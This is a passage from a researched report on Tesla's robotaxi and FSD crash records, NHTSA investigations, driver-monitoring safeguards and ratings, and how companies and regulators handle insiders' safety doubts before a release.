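By late November 2026, NHTSA's data included 43 robotaxi crashes. Motorhead counts 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. Tesla started removing monitors in January, and its driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to Motorhead, or about 83,000 miles per reported crash. Tesla gives a higher total of 3.11 million miles by mid-October, which would be about 130,000 miles per crash.

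Neither figure is worse than the 57,000 miles per crash in the early months with monitors, but this doesn't prove that monitors were useless. Tesla presumably removed them first where it thought the cars drove best, and the software changed in the meantime. Most of the crashes were very minor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median speed of 1 mph just before the crash, and none happened on a motorway. These crashes are therefore weak evidence about the failures labellers feared most, such as missing a pedestrian at 30 mph.

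Tesla claimed in its October safety report that its driverless robotaxis had injured nobody, according to AutoGuide. However, The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a report to NHTSA about a robotaxi that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph in Dallas in September. One of the two passengers said they had sought medical care, and the federal record lists a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may not have counted this as an injury because its only evidence was the passenger's account.

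Five of the robotaxi crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that in one of them, the operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph after it failed to move. In at least four of the five cases, the software had stopped or couldn't continue without help. Tesla's driverless record therefore includes an undisclosed amount of human driving. Waymo, by contrast, told a senator in February that its staff don't drive its cars remotely.

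### Has NHTSA found the same faults?

Several of the failures that labellers described are also in NHTSA's files. Reuters counted four active investigations of FSD and Autopilot in May 2026. The most advanced investigation covers driving in fog, sun glare and dust, where Tesla's engineers had worried about relying on cameras. NHTSA opened it in October 2024, after a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian. The agency upgraded it in March 2026 to cover more than 3.2 million cars, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The agency has evidence that FSD can fail to detect when its cameras can't see properly, and that in some crashes it warned the driver too late. In other cases, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

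The upgrade means NHTSA thinks the problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The upgrade isn't a finding that the cars are defective.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025 into cars on FSD that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua report. NHTSA is also looking at how FSD behaves near railway crossings, a problem Tesla had assigned to its labellers. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that NHTSA had 62 complaints by December, and that many drivers in the crashes said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to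 be ready to intervene at all times.

A further investigation examines whether Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA (2026) also began evaluating a petition in October 2026 about robotaxis that exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency had four reports, three of them from social media, and knew of no crashes. It has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. The petition is consistent with what five labellers said about speeding, but four reports are very little evidence.

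NHTSA's investigations are only partly independent of the insiders' accounts. The agency opened the first two FSD investigations before the labellers spoke to Reuters, so those interviews didn't prompt them. But the labellers could have read about the investigations, and Tesla often assigned them to work on faults that had already been in the news. Crashes with police reports and injured people are the best corroboration, because they don't depend on a labeller's memory.

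The investigations also don't provide a reliable failure rate, because a driver who brakes in time at a red light will rarely write to a regulator. Owners had driven more than 6 billion miles on FSD by November 2025, so 62 complaints would mean about one red-light or wrong-way incident per 100 million miles, which is too low to be credible.

Individual crashes can mislead in the other direction. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three other fatal crashes in which Tesla's system was reportedly on. The public records are redacted, so outsiders can't tell what part the software played.

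### Whose word to take, and for what

A person's distrust is evidence of danger only if that person would be less likely to distrust a safe car. Suppose 80% of labellers would refuse to ride if the software were dangerous, and 60% would refuse even if it were safe, because their work consists of watching it fail. For someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, one labeller's refusal should raise the probability of danger from 50% to 57%. Suppose also that an engineer who has seen the crash totals would refuse 80% of the time if the car were dangerous but only 10% of the time if it were safe. That engineer's refusal should raise the probability from 50% to 89%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an insider's access to data matters more than the strength of their distrust.

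Seven labellers also shouldn't count as seven separate pieces of evidence, because they worked for the same company, often watched similar clips and may have talked to each other about them.

Former employees may have grievances, and those without any have less reason to call a reporter. But Tesla has much more at stake. Reuters describes full autonomy as a central promise behind the company's $1.6 trillion stock-market value. Tesla also controls the data and chooses the comparisons. Its choices about airbag crashes, older cars and the five-second window all make FSD look safer, while honest mistakes would be more likely to include some that made it look less safe.

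Each side is most believable when it admits something that weakens its own case. Tesla told European regulators that where and when drivers use FSD could distort its comparison. Two of the labellers, while criticising the software, acknowledged that each update improved some of the car's driving.

Insiders can establish that a type of failure exists, as the labellers who saw the school-bus clips did. A low crash rate doesn't refute them. They are also the best witnesses to what a company knew, which faults it put off fixing and how much it prepared a route, and emails and staffing records can confirm much of this. An engineer who has seen the crash data can warn that a company's safety claims are wrong, as the former Tesla engineer did, but it took Reuters and outside researchers to show where the calculation went wrong.

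Insiders can also sometimes support a claim about readiness without an exact rate. Manually driven Teslas have an airbag crash about every 2 million miles. If engineers with access to the data reported that drivers had to prevent a crash of that severity every 10,000 miles on FSD, the car would be unfit to drive unsupervised even if their figure were wrong by a factor of 20. A labeller's impression that failures are common is too vague for this, because it could mean one per 1,000 miles or one per million.

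It is much less clear whether owners are safer with FSD on. The advantage in Tesla's data is about two-fold, and selective use could produce a difference nearly that large. Settling the question requires crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads in similar conditions, which alarming clips can't provide, however many there are. Judging whether the latest version is safer than the previous one requires the same kind of data.

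## How can supervision be made to depend less on trust?

Carmakers can monitor drivers' attention and warn those who stop watching the road, rather than rely on drivers to trust the car only as much as it deserves. Drivers usually respond to the warnings, but some learn to satisfy the sensor without watching the road any more closely. Carmakers can also limit where and how fast the system runs, and design it so that the driver still does some of the driving. Employers of paid supervisors have more options, because they can set the hours, add a second person and review recordings.

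The evidence on owners comes from two small field studies, a set of safety ratings and federal investigations. The sources on test crews are mostly published guidance and accounts of what went wrong at particular companies, with hardly any measurements of which precautions work.

### Sensors for hands and eyes

Older driver monitoring systems measure turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel and warn the driver if they detect none for a while. This is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, and an attentive driver may hold it too lightly to register. In the 2016 Florida crash that killed Joshua Brown, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Those readings don't show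 how much of the remaining time he spent looking at the road.

Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes and assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windscreen or the central screen. This is much closer to measuring attention, but these systems would still have classified the Swedish drivers who hit the rubbish bag as attentive.

Some drivers deliberately defeat the checks, whichever sensor the car uses. IIHS therefore tests how well systems resist tampering and detect ordinary inattention.

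### From a reminder to a lockout

If the driver ignores the first warning, most systems add louder or more noticeable ones, and some eventually slow the car. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) calls for two kinds of alert, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. Within 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind or begin to slow down, and by 35 seconds it should be slowing in any case. It should then summon help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive.

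These limits are long compared with the time in which a crash develops. At 70 mph, a car covers about 310 metres in 10 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in 35. The drivers on the Swedish track had about three seconds to avoid the obstacle. A reminder after ten seconds comes too late for a driver who has just looked away with a stopped lorry ahead. At best, reminders shorten periods of inattention, so fewer hazards arise during them. The slowdown is mainly for a driver who has fallen asleep, become ill or decided to ignore the reminders.

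### What drivers learned from the warnings

IIHS and MIT lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation, and recorded a month of their driving. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering wheel's torque sensor. The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). They had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of the warnings.

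Drivers typically responded within three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalations fell by 64%, but the rate of first reminders rose by 26%. Around the time of the warnings, drivers also looked away more, did more unrelated things and had both hands off the wheel more often. They had learned how long they had to respond and what they had to do. A company that looked only at escalations would wrongly conclude that its customers were becoming much more attentive.

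Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that carmakers need better safeguards to ensure that drivers who change their behavior also pay attention. That seems right, although the study had no group that drove without reminders, and such a group might have become even less attentive as its members grew bored or came to trust the car. Sixteen of the escalations ended in a lockout, and 12 of those involved the same driver, so lockouts evidently did little to deter that driver.

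A companion study followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated its Pilot Assist system twice during the study, so the researchers compared three groups of drivers. All three groups did distracting things, such as eating or using a phone, more often with the system on than when driving manually. Drivers in the third group had the updated attention reminders, yet they were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove more on motorways, so this result doesn't prove that the new reminders were useless.

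### The 2024 ratings

In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 systems, one as acceptable, two as marginal and 11 as poor. None met every requirement for monitoring the driver, and only General Motors' Super Cruise met every requirement for emergencies. The table gives six of the results, from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Shared steering | Safety features |
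|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Good | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |
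| Tesla FSD Beta | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |

"Shared steering" means that lane centring stays on when the driver adjusts the wheel. The last column shows whether the automation works only when seat belts are fastened and automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention are switched on.

Every category has at least one system that did well, so carmakers already know how to build each safeguard. IIHS president David Harkey thought some of the fixes might need only a software update. But the ratings cover only safeguards, and nobody has shown that owners of the better-rated cars crash less. The Tesla results are old, since IIHS tested software from before the company's December 2023 recall. In January 2026 the institute's table still listed the same 14 systems. IIHS plans to add driver attention monitoring to the criteria for its safety awards, according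 to Kelley Blue Book's *45 vehicles win top IIHS safety award*. Carmakers advertise those awards, so the new criterion may influence them more than a separate table of mostly poor ratings.

### Tesla's recall

Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, essentially every one it had sold in the US with Autopilot, to update their software. The company conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA, which had been investigating Autopilot, similarly concluded that its controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

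In April 2024 NHTSA closed that investigation and opened another into whether the update was enough. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes involving updated cars. It also records Tesla's statement that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers can easily reverse that part. Drivers who most need a safeguard will benefit least from it if they can switch it off.

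NHTSA's own tests are better evidence than the 20 crashes, which mean little without the mileage or a comparable count from before the update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency couldn't identify any difference in how soon the old and new software began giving warnings when the cabin camera was obscured and couldn't monitor the driver.

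By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but more than two years after opening its inquiry, NHTSA appears to have published no conclusion about whether the update works.

It is also unclear whether Tesla has relaxed its checks since Musk spoke of letting drivers text. Tesla hadn't allowed texting by May 2026, but it could let drivers look away for longer in any update without announcing the change. The IIHS ratings are too old to show such a change, and the recall reports don't cover how strict the software is. To find out, someone would have to repeat the same test on each major version.

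### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

Ford's BlueCruise has a camera and earned a good rating for its attention reminders. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hands-free hit stationary cars at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the crashes.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen. He glanced at the road three times, never for more than 0.4 seconds. The NTSB found that each glance restarted the countdown to the next warning, so the system treated him as attentive over the last 165 metres.

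The IIHS rating and the NTSB's criticism are compatible because IIHS described a test in which the driver deliberately kept looking away, whereas the driver in San Antonio kept glancing up. For a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing body, a car must warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, even if the driver glances up in between. Only a two-second look at the road resets the clock. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system meeting that standard should have warned him.

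Another warning might not have prevented the crash. BlueCruise had already warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, and each time he went back to the screen. A system that treated a second warning within half a minute as more serious than the first, and began to slow the car, might have helped more.

The Philadelphia crash had other causes too. The driver was impaired, was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and was probably using a phone. The NTSB found that Ford's camera system couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in front of it, so she could have used the phone without triggering an alert. Driving at the limit would have given the car's collision warning and emergency braking a better chance to work.

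The NTSB concludes more broadly that designing the automation to keep drivers engaged is a stronger approach than monitoring them. It cites research in which systems that shared the steering with the driver kept their lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged, because drivers could feel that the steering was imperfect. This fits the guess that ProPILOT's shared steering partly explains its users' caution. The benefit depends on drivers keeping their hands on the wheel, so hands-free systems don't provide it.

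Limits on use need even less cooperation from the driver. Ford allows hands-free driving only on mapped roads, a limit the NTSB approved of. But the hands-on version of Ford's BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph, and drivers could switch off emergency braking while the automation was on. IIHS wants automation to be unavailable above 80 mph.

### Europe's rules and America's recommendations

The main international rule for partial automation is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It came into force in September 2024 and calls these products driver control assistance systems. It requires carmakers to get approval for a system before selling it, and it covers validating the system and monitoring it in operation. In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which covers driver monitoring.

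The EU also requires a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns about distraction. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The system works during manual driving as well as with the automation on.

But the UN rules are becoming more permissive about what the car may do. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed changes that would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council criticises the changes as an opening for risky "Level 2++" technology. IIHS, by contrast, gives a good rating only if the driver starts or confirms every lane change.

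The changes also strengthen driver monitoring. Norway's representative welcomed this but feared that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The working party sent the draft to the UN forum that adopts such regulations. A separate April proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Europe therefore seems to expect that cameras can replace the hands-on requirement. The Ford crashes suggest that whether they can depends heavily on how the carmaker programs them.

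The NTSB has been asking the US government for driver monitoring standards since 2020. It originally asked NHTSA to develop them with SAE International, which didn't respond. In letters from April 2026, the NTSB (2026) instead asked NHTSA to require monitoring in every new car capable of Level 2 driving. The system would have to warn drivers about repeated short glances away, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it. The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on keeping drivers engaged and setting maximum speeds, and asked Ford to improve its monitoring and keep emergency braking on.

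These recommendations have no legal force. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford promised to take them "under serious consideration", and that NHTSA said it would review them and had three investigations of BlueCruise pending. The NTSB wanted replies within 90 days, but a federal rule would take far longer.

Another obstacle is that NHTSA can't easily tell which safeguards prevent crashes, because a carmaker that hears about few of its crashes will look safer than one that hears about most of them, whatever monitoring either uses. Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes and other incidents involving Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. That must partly reflect how much people use its systems, but Tesla's cars also report crashes automatically. Ford, by contrast, learned about one of its two fatal crashes from a message board and about the other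 from the NTSB.

### Supervising paid supervisors

An employer can ask much more of a safety driver than a carmaker can ask of a customer. The main published guidance for test drivers is SAE International's J3018, which is voluntary. It covers prototypes of automated driving systems, a term SAE reserves for Level 3 and above. A company testing a Level 2 product can argue that the guidance doesn't apply, although its drivers do much the same job as those in a prototype robotaxi.

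The simplest precaution is to put a second person in the car. Uber stopped doing this before the Tempe crash and partly resumed it afterwards. If each person independently misses one danger in ten, both will miss the same danger one time in 100. But people who share a task may rely on each other. If the second person misses half of what the first misses, the pair misses one danger in 20. The second person is more useful if the company gives them a separate job, such as watching the driver as well as the road, and leaves record-keeping until the car has stopped.

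Shift limits are harder to set. The Chinese safety drivers typically drove for no more than an hour before a break, whereas people watching Mackworth's pointer began to miss more signals after half an hour. City driving is more stimulating than watching a pointer, so an hour may be reasonable. A company could check by comparing recordings of the first and last ten minutes of each drive. It may also need to shorten shifts as its software improves and the work gets duller.

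Cameras in the cab help only if someone uses the recordings. Suppose a safety driver is on the phone 10% of the time. A manager who checks 22 randomly chosen minutes has about a 90% chance of catching it, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. Checking a team of 15 drivers this way would take five and a half hours. Checking the 38 operators in the Medrano lawsuit would take about 14, in addition to the other work he says he had to do. Limiting the number of operators per manager makes such checks feasible. Software can also alert the driver immediately, as it does in privately owned cars, so the manager can concentrate on drivers who trigger many alerts.

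Retraining drivers after software updates would address the complaint that engineers explained only roughly what had changed. Classroom training barely reduced crashes on the Swedish track, so a list of known faults probably isn't enough. Drivers could practise responding to those faults on a closed course before taking a new version onto public roads. Doing this for every minor update would be expensive, but a company could reserve it for versions that change how the car brakes, steers or gives way, and release those versions less often.

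Companies can also stop asking drivers to wait and see what the car will do. When a driver takes over early, engineers can replay the recording in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the driver had waited. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well they model other road users, but a wrong estimate doesn't injure anyone.

### Will strict monitoring put drivers off?

Carmakers reasonably worry that if a car warns people too often, they may stop using the automation and lose whatever safety it provides. The Tesla volunteers already had a hand on the wheel for about half of the warnings they got, which would be irritating.

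The 2022 survey of regular users is mildly reassuring. IIHS reported that some called the reminders annoying, but the vast majority found them helpful and said they felt safer with them. A slim majority of those who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. After the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, though, most of the people surveyed agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. The survey didn't include people who had stopped using their systems because of the warnings.

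Disuse also matters only if the automation makes driving safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people crash 10 times over some distance when driving manually, 12 times with lightly monitored automation and 8 times with strictly monitored automation. Even if strict monitoring makes them drive manually for half their miles, they will crash 9 times, still fewer than 12. But if they crash 7 times with light monitoring and 6 with strict monitoring, the same switch to manual driving raises the total from 7 to 8. The objection therefore depends on evidence that lightly monitored automation is already safer than manual driving. IIHS thinks there is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. Tesla's comparison of its own cars suggests a benefit, but selective use could explain much of it.

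A stronger version of the objection is that people who want to text will turn the system off and text anyway, leaving nothing to steer the car while they do. That may well happen. The EU's answer is to monitor drivers during manual driving too, which removes most of the incentive to switch the system off. Carmakers can also make monitoring less annoying without making it more lenient by using cameras, which can avoid many of the false alarms that torque sensors give to drivers who are watching the road.

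### Should Level 2 exist at all?

Google gave up driver assistance because its managers doubted that people could supervise a car that rarely failed. On this view, better monitoring only partly makes up for a bad division of labour between driver and car, and companies should either leave the driver with real work to do or build a car that needs no driver. Bainbridge's argument and Waymo's low crash rate both support this view.

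The main reply is that most owners can't choose a Waymo instead, because driverless services cover only a few cities. If these owners lose lane centring, they will drive manually. Whether that is worse depends on the same unsettled question about the safety of partial automation. Abolishing Level 2 also wouldn't end supervision, because companies developing driverless cars need safety drivers until the software is ready. But it would move the job from customers to trained employees with limited hours, whose employer would be responsible for checking that they were watching.

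The argument also doesn't apply equally to every Level 2 system. Drivers still have something to do in a car that works only on motorways, keeps its lane imperfectly and needs help with the steering. But when a hands-free car can overtake without being prompted, the driver has little to do except watch, which people do badly. A regulator could continue to allow the first kind of system and require the second to meet the standards for self-driving cars, with the manufacturer responsible when it fails.

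## How could companies and regulators use insiders' doubts when deciding on a release?

A company can take a doubt into account by recording it, requiring a named person to answer it, and letting a board delay the launch if the answer is poor. Waymo and Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, say they do much of this. Regulators can ask to see the answers and give workers a way to report doubts without going through their managers. But US law mainly rewards workers for exposing violations, and software can be unready for release without breaking any rule.

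The evidence consists mostly of companies' descriptions of their own procedures, along with the law. It can show that workers have somewhere to report doubts, but not that a board would cancel a launch its chief executive had already announced.

### Attaching a doubt to a claim

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. In Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the main claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. That claim rests on smaller ones, which rest on evidence such as test results. Aurora writes separate cases for lorries with and without an operator on board, because claims about an operator's training can't support a driverless launch.

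Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its car stops for school buses, citing 500 simulated encounters. A labeller remembers a clip in which a tree hid half of the bus's stop sign and the car drove past. Engineers check the simulations and find that none includes a partly hidden sign. The evidence no longer supports the claim, although the labeller hasn't shown that the car fails often. The company can test such cases, keep the car away from schools when buses are running, or have a named executive accept the risk.

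*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team that writes Waymo's safety case is independent of the people who develop and run its safety methods. This helps the team find "epistemic defeaters", which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports a claim. Another internal reviewer checks for bias. All these people work for Waymo, so they may share its assumptions. Labellers and safety drivers could help because they see failures that nobody thought to simulate. A company could also require a written answer to every recorded objection before it completes a safety case.

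A safety case helps less in deciding how safe is safe enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to set that standard. It concludes that the hardest problem is judging whether the evidence is sufficient, rather than producing more of it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry doesn't agree on how to build the case for a launch. An insider with doubts can show that a claim lacks support, but the company still chooses the standard. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a bad result. But Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, so outsiders can't check them.

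### Who can stop a launch?

Waymo judges each release against 12 criteria, such as predicted collision risk and compliance with traffic rules. The expert responsible for each method reports on the results, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. According to Favarò and colleagues, single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted others already under way. They don't describe the events, so it is unclear whether any of them was a worker's warning.

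The board can also approve a release with conditions. It can bar driving in dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage or allow fewer miles in a less familiar city. Conditions make doubts easier to act on, because an engineer who thinks the car handles fog badly only has to persuade executives to keep the cars out of fog, not to cancel the launch.

At Aurora, a Safety Review Board examines every release and can demand more work before approving it. Its members include the heads of software, hardware and operations, and the chief executive is ultimately accountable. They have the authority to order changes, but they also have launch dates to meet. An outside board, chaired by a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, advises Aurora, but the internal board makes the decision. A company that wanted a stronger check could give its head of safety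 a veto, or at least record who voted against a launch and why.

### Doubts that arise between launches

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB urged Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide routine for finding and controlling risks. Such systems are common in aviation and have four parts: a policy that makes particular people accountable, a process for assessing risks, checks on whether the precautions work, and training that encourages people to speak up.

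Aurora accepts safety concerns from employees, contractors and vendors. Its safety staff investigate each report with relevant experts, look for the cause and assign any corrective work. Employees can also report a problem so that Aurora can consider grounding the fleet. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), anyone at Waymo can submit a concern too, and engineers on call day and night can take all or part of the fleet off the road.

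Tesla's labellers can also raise doubts, since part of their job is to escalate problems to engineers, Reuters reports. But a doubt that reaches only one engineer is easy to lose. One of the Swedish human-factors experts interviewed by Muhammad and colleagues said that getting knowledge to the right people took "a lot of walking" around the company's premises. Others said their companies had no proper way to store lessons from past projects. In a labelling department with high turnover, the person who remembers a fault may well have left by the next release.

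In June 2024 Aurora hired the inspection company TÜV SÜD to audit its system. Over two months the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed managers and randomly chosen employees. Random selection has an advantage over journalism because it reaches people who wouldn't have volunteered to talk. The auditors' praise deserves some caution, since Aurora hired them and announced the result. A regulator could use the same method without letting the company choose the auditor.

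### What aviation does with confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and reported it to their airline. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

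Two years later the US had a national scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report with questions, and they remove names before sharing it. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also usually waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

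A similar scheme for automated cars would let one company learn from another's near misses. Analysts could also ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with an anonymous letter like the one about Cruise. But the people who report would be harder to protect than pilots are. Only a few people at Tesla may have seen a particular near-miss clip, so a manager could guess which of them reported it, whereas thousands of pilots might have written about a confusing approach. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but NASA can't promise a labeller that Tesla won't fire them. The scheme would suit safety drivers better than labellers, because drivers may be reporting their own lapses and fear official punishment as well as dismissal.

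### Scoring staff estimates

A company could also test how accurate its workers' doubts are. Before each release, it would ask labellers, safety drivers and engineers to estimate separately how many takeovers per 1,000 miles the new software will need on a named route. It would then test the software there and compare the results with their estimates. The numbers below are invented.

| Release | Labellers' estimate | Safety drivers' estimate | Engineers' estimate | Result |
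|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The labellers' estimates were the least accurate. They were about four times the true rate every time, as you might expect from people who watch clips selected for failures. The engineers' estimates averaged about half the true rate, and the safety drivers' were about right on average but less consistent than the labellers'. But only the labellers correctly predicted that each release would be better than the last. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was badly calibrated but had good resolution. Because their error was steady, the company can correct it by dividing their estimates by four.

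Suppose the labellers predict 20 takeovers per 1,000 miles for a fourth release, the safety drivers 2 and the engineers 1. After correction, these become 5, 2 and 2. If the labellers get half the weight because their record is more consistent, and the other groups get a quarter each, the combined estimate is 3.5. A company that had set a limit of 3 beforehand would postpone the launch and test further. If it had ignored the labellers, it would have expected 2 and gone ahead. The company should also ask why the labellers' estimate has more than doubled since the third release, because they may have seen a new fault.

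The test has to measure the takeover rate precisely enough to score anyone's forecast against it. At three takeovers per 1,000 miles, a 2,000-mile test would produce about six, which is consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 6.5 per 1,000 miles. A 10,000-mile test would produce about 30 and narrow the range to between 2 and 4.3. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day could finish the longer test in five days. Even so, three releases are too few to justify precise weights, so a company should change the weights slowly.

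Safety drivers could also improve their score by taking over more or less often. Waymo and Aurora already replay takeovers in simulation, so a company could count only those that turn out to be necessary. It should also keep its instructions to drivers the same. Scoring groups instead of individuals, and keeping the scores out of performance reviews, would stop people from giving whichever estimate seems safest for their careers.

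This is an illustration, and none of Waymo's 12 published criteria resembles it. But Waymo uses new measures in its reviews for a while before deciding whether to make them formal criteria, and staff estimates could start the same way. Other kinds of staff forecast have worked reasonably well. In 2015, the economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that internal prediction markets at Google and Ford, where employees bet on business outcomes, forecast more accurately than experts, although Google's employees were too optimistic.

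The method works only for events that happen often enough to score people's estimates of them. Fatal crashes on one route are too rare. A poor score also shouldn't discredit an insider's report of a specific fault.

### What US law protects

A worker who doesn't trust the company's own channels can go to NHTSA. Since 2012, federal law has barred vehicle manufacturers, part suppliers and dealerships from punishing employees who report a safety defect or violation to the company or the government. A worker who is punished has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If Medrano, the manager who is suing Tesla, is relying on this law, he had to complain by 28 October 2025.

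NHTSA can also pay for information. Under the agency's rule, *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act* (2024), a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected if these exceed $1 million. The best-known award came before the rule. In 2021 NHTSA paid $24.3 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had first reported his concerns in 2016, according to CBT News' *NHTSA Finalizes Whistleblower Award Program Rules*. An award of that size implies penalties of at least $81 million. It could persuade someone to risk a career, but a whistleblower who loses their job might have to go five years without a salary before receiving it.

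These awards are badly suited to doubts about a release. If a labeller's warning persuades a company to postpone a launch, there may be no violation, no penalty and so no award. The information must also be original, which could exclude a fault that is already in the news. Someone whose company has a reporting system that protects against retaliation must normally report the problem there first, unless they reasonably expect retaliation or the company already knows about the problem.

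The award must also come from a case under the main vehicle-safety law. Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024) explains that penalties under other laws don't count, even if the case involves vehicle safety. When Reuters asked NHTSA about the safety statistics that the former Tesla engineer thought were inflated, the agency referred it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising. If the FTC fined Tesla for false advertising, the engineer would get nothing from NHTSA's programme.

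Contractors have weaker protection than employees. Like employees, current and former contractors can report to NHTSA, and they can qualify for awards. But the ban on retaliation refers to employees, so a contractor who loses work after making a report may have no claim. Someone who labels video for an outside supplier, as the Nairobi workers did for Tesla, might struggle to establish which company counts as their employer.

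Confidentiality agreements don't prevent all reporting. A 2016 federal law protects people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Courts also often refuse to enforce contracts that forbid reporting lawbreaking to the authorities. But a worker may need a lawyer to be sure these protections apply, and neither clearly covers someone who sends a clip to a journalist. Both are also harder to rely on if the worker merely thinks the software needs another six months.

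### What regulators can see without insiders

Since 2021, NHTSA's standing general order has required companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. For Level 2 systems, the order covers only the more serious crashes. The reports don't include the miles driven, so NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from them. They also arrive only after the software is on the road.

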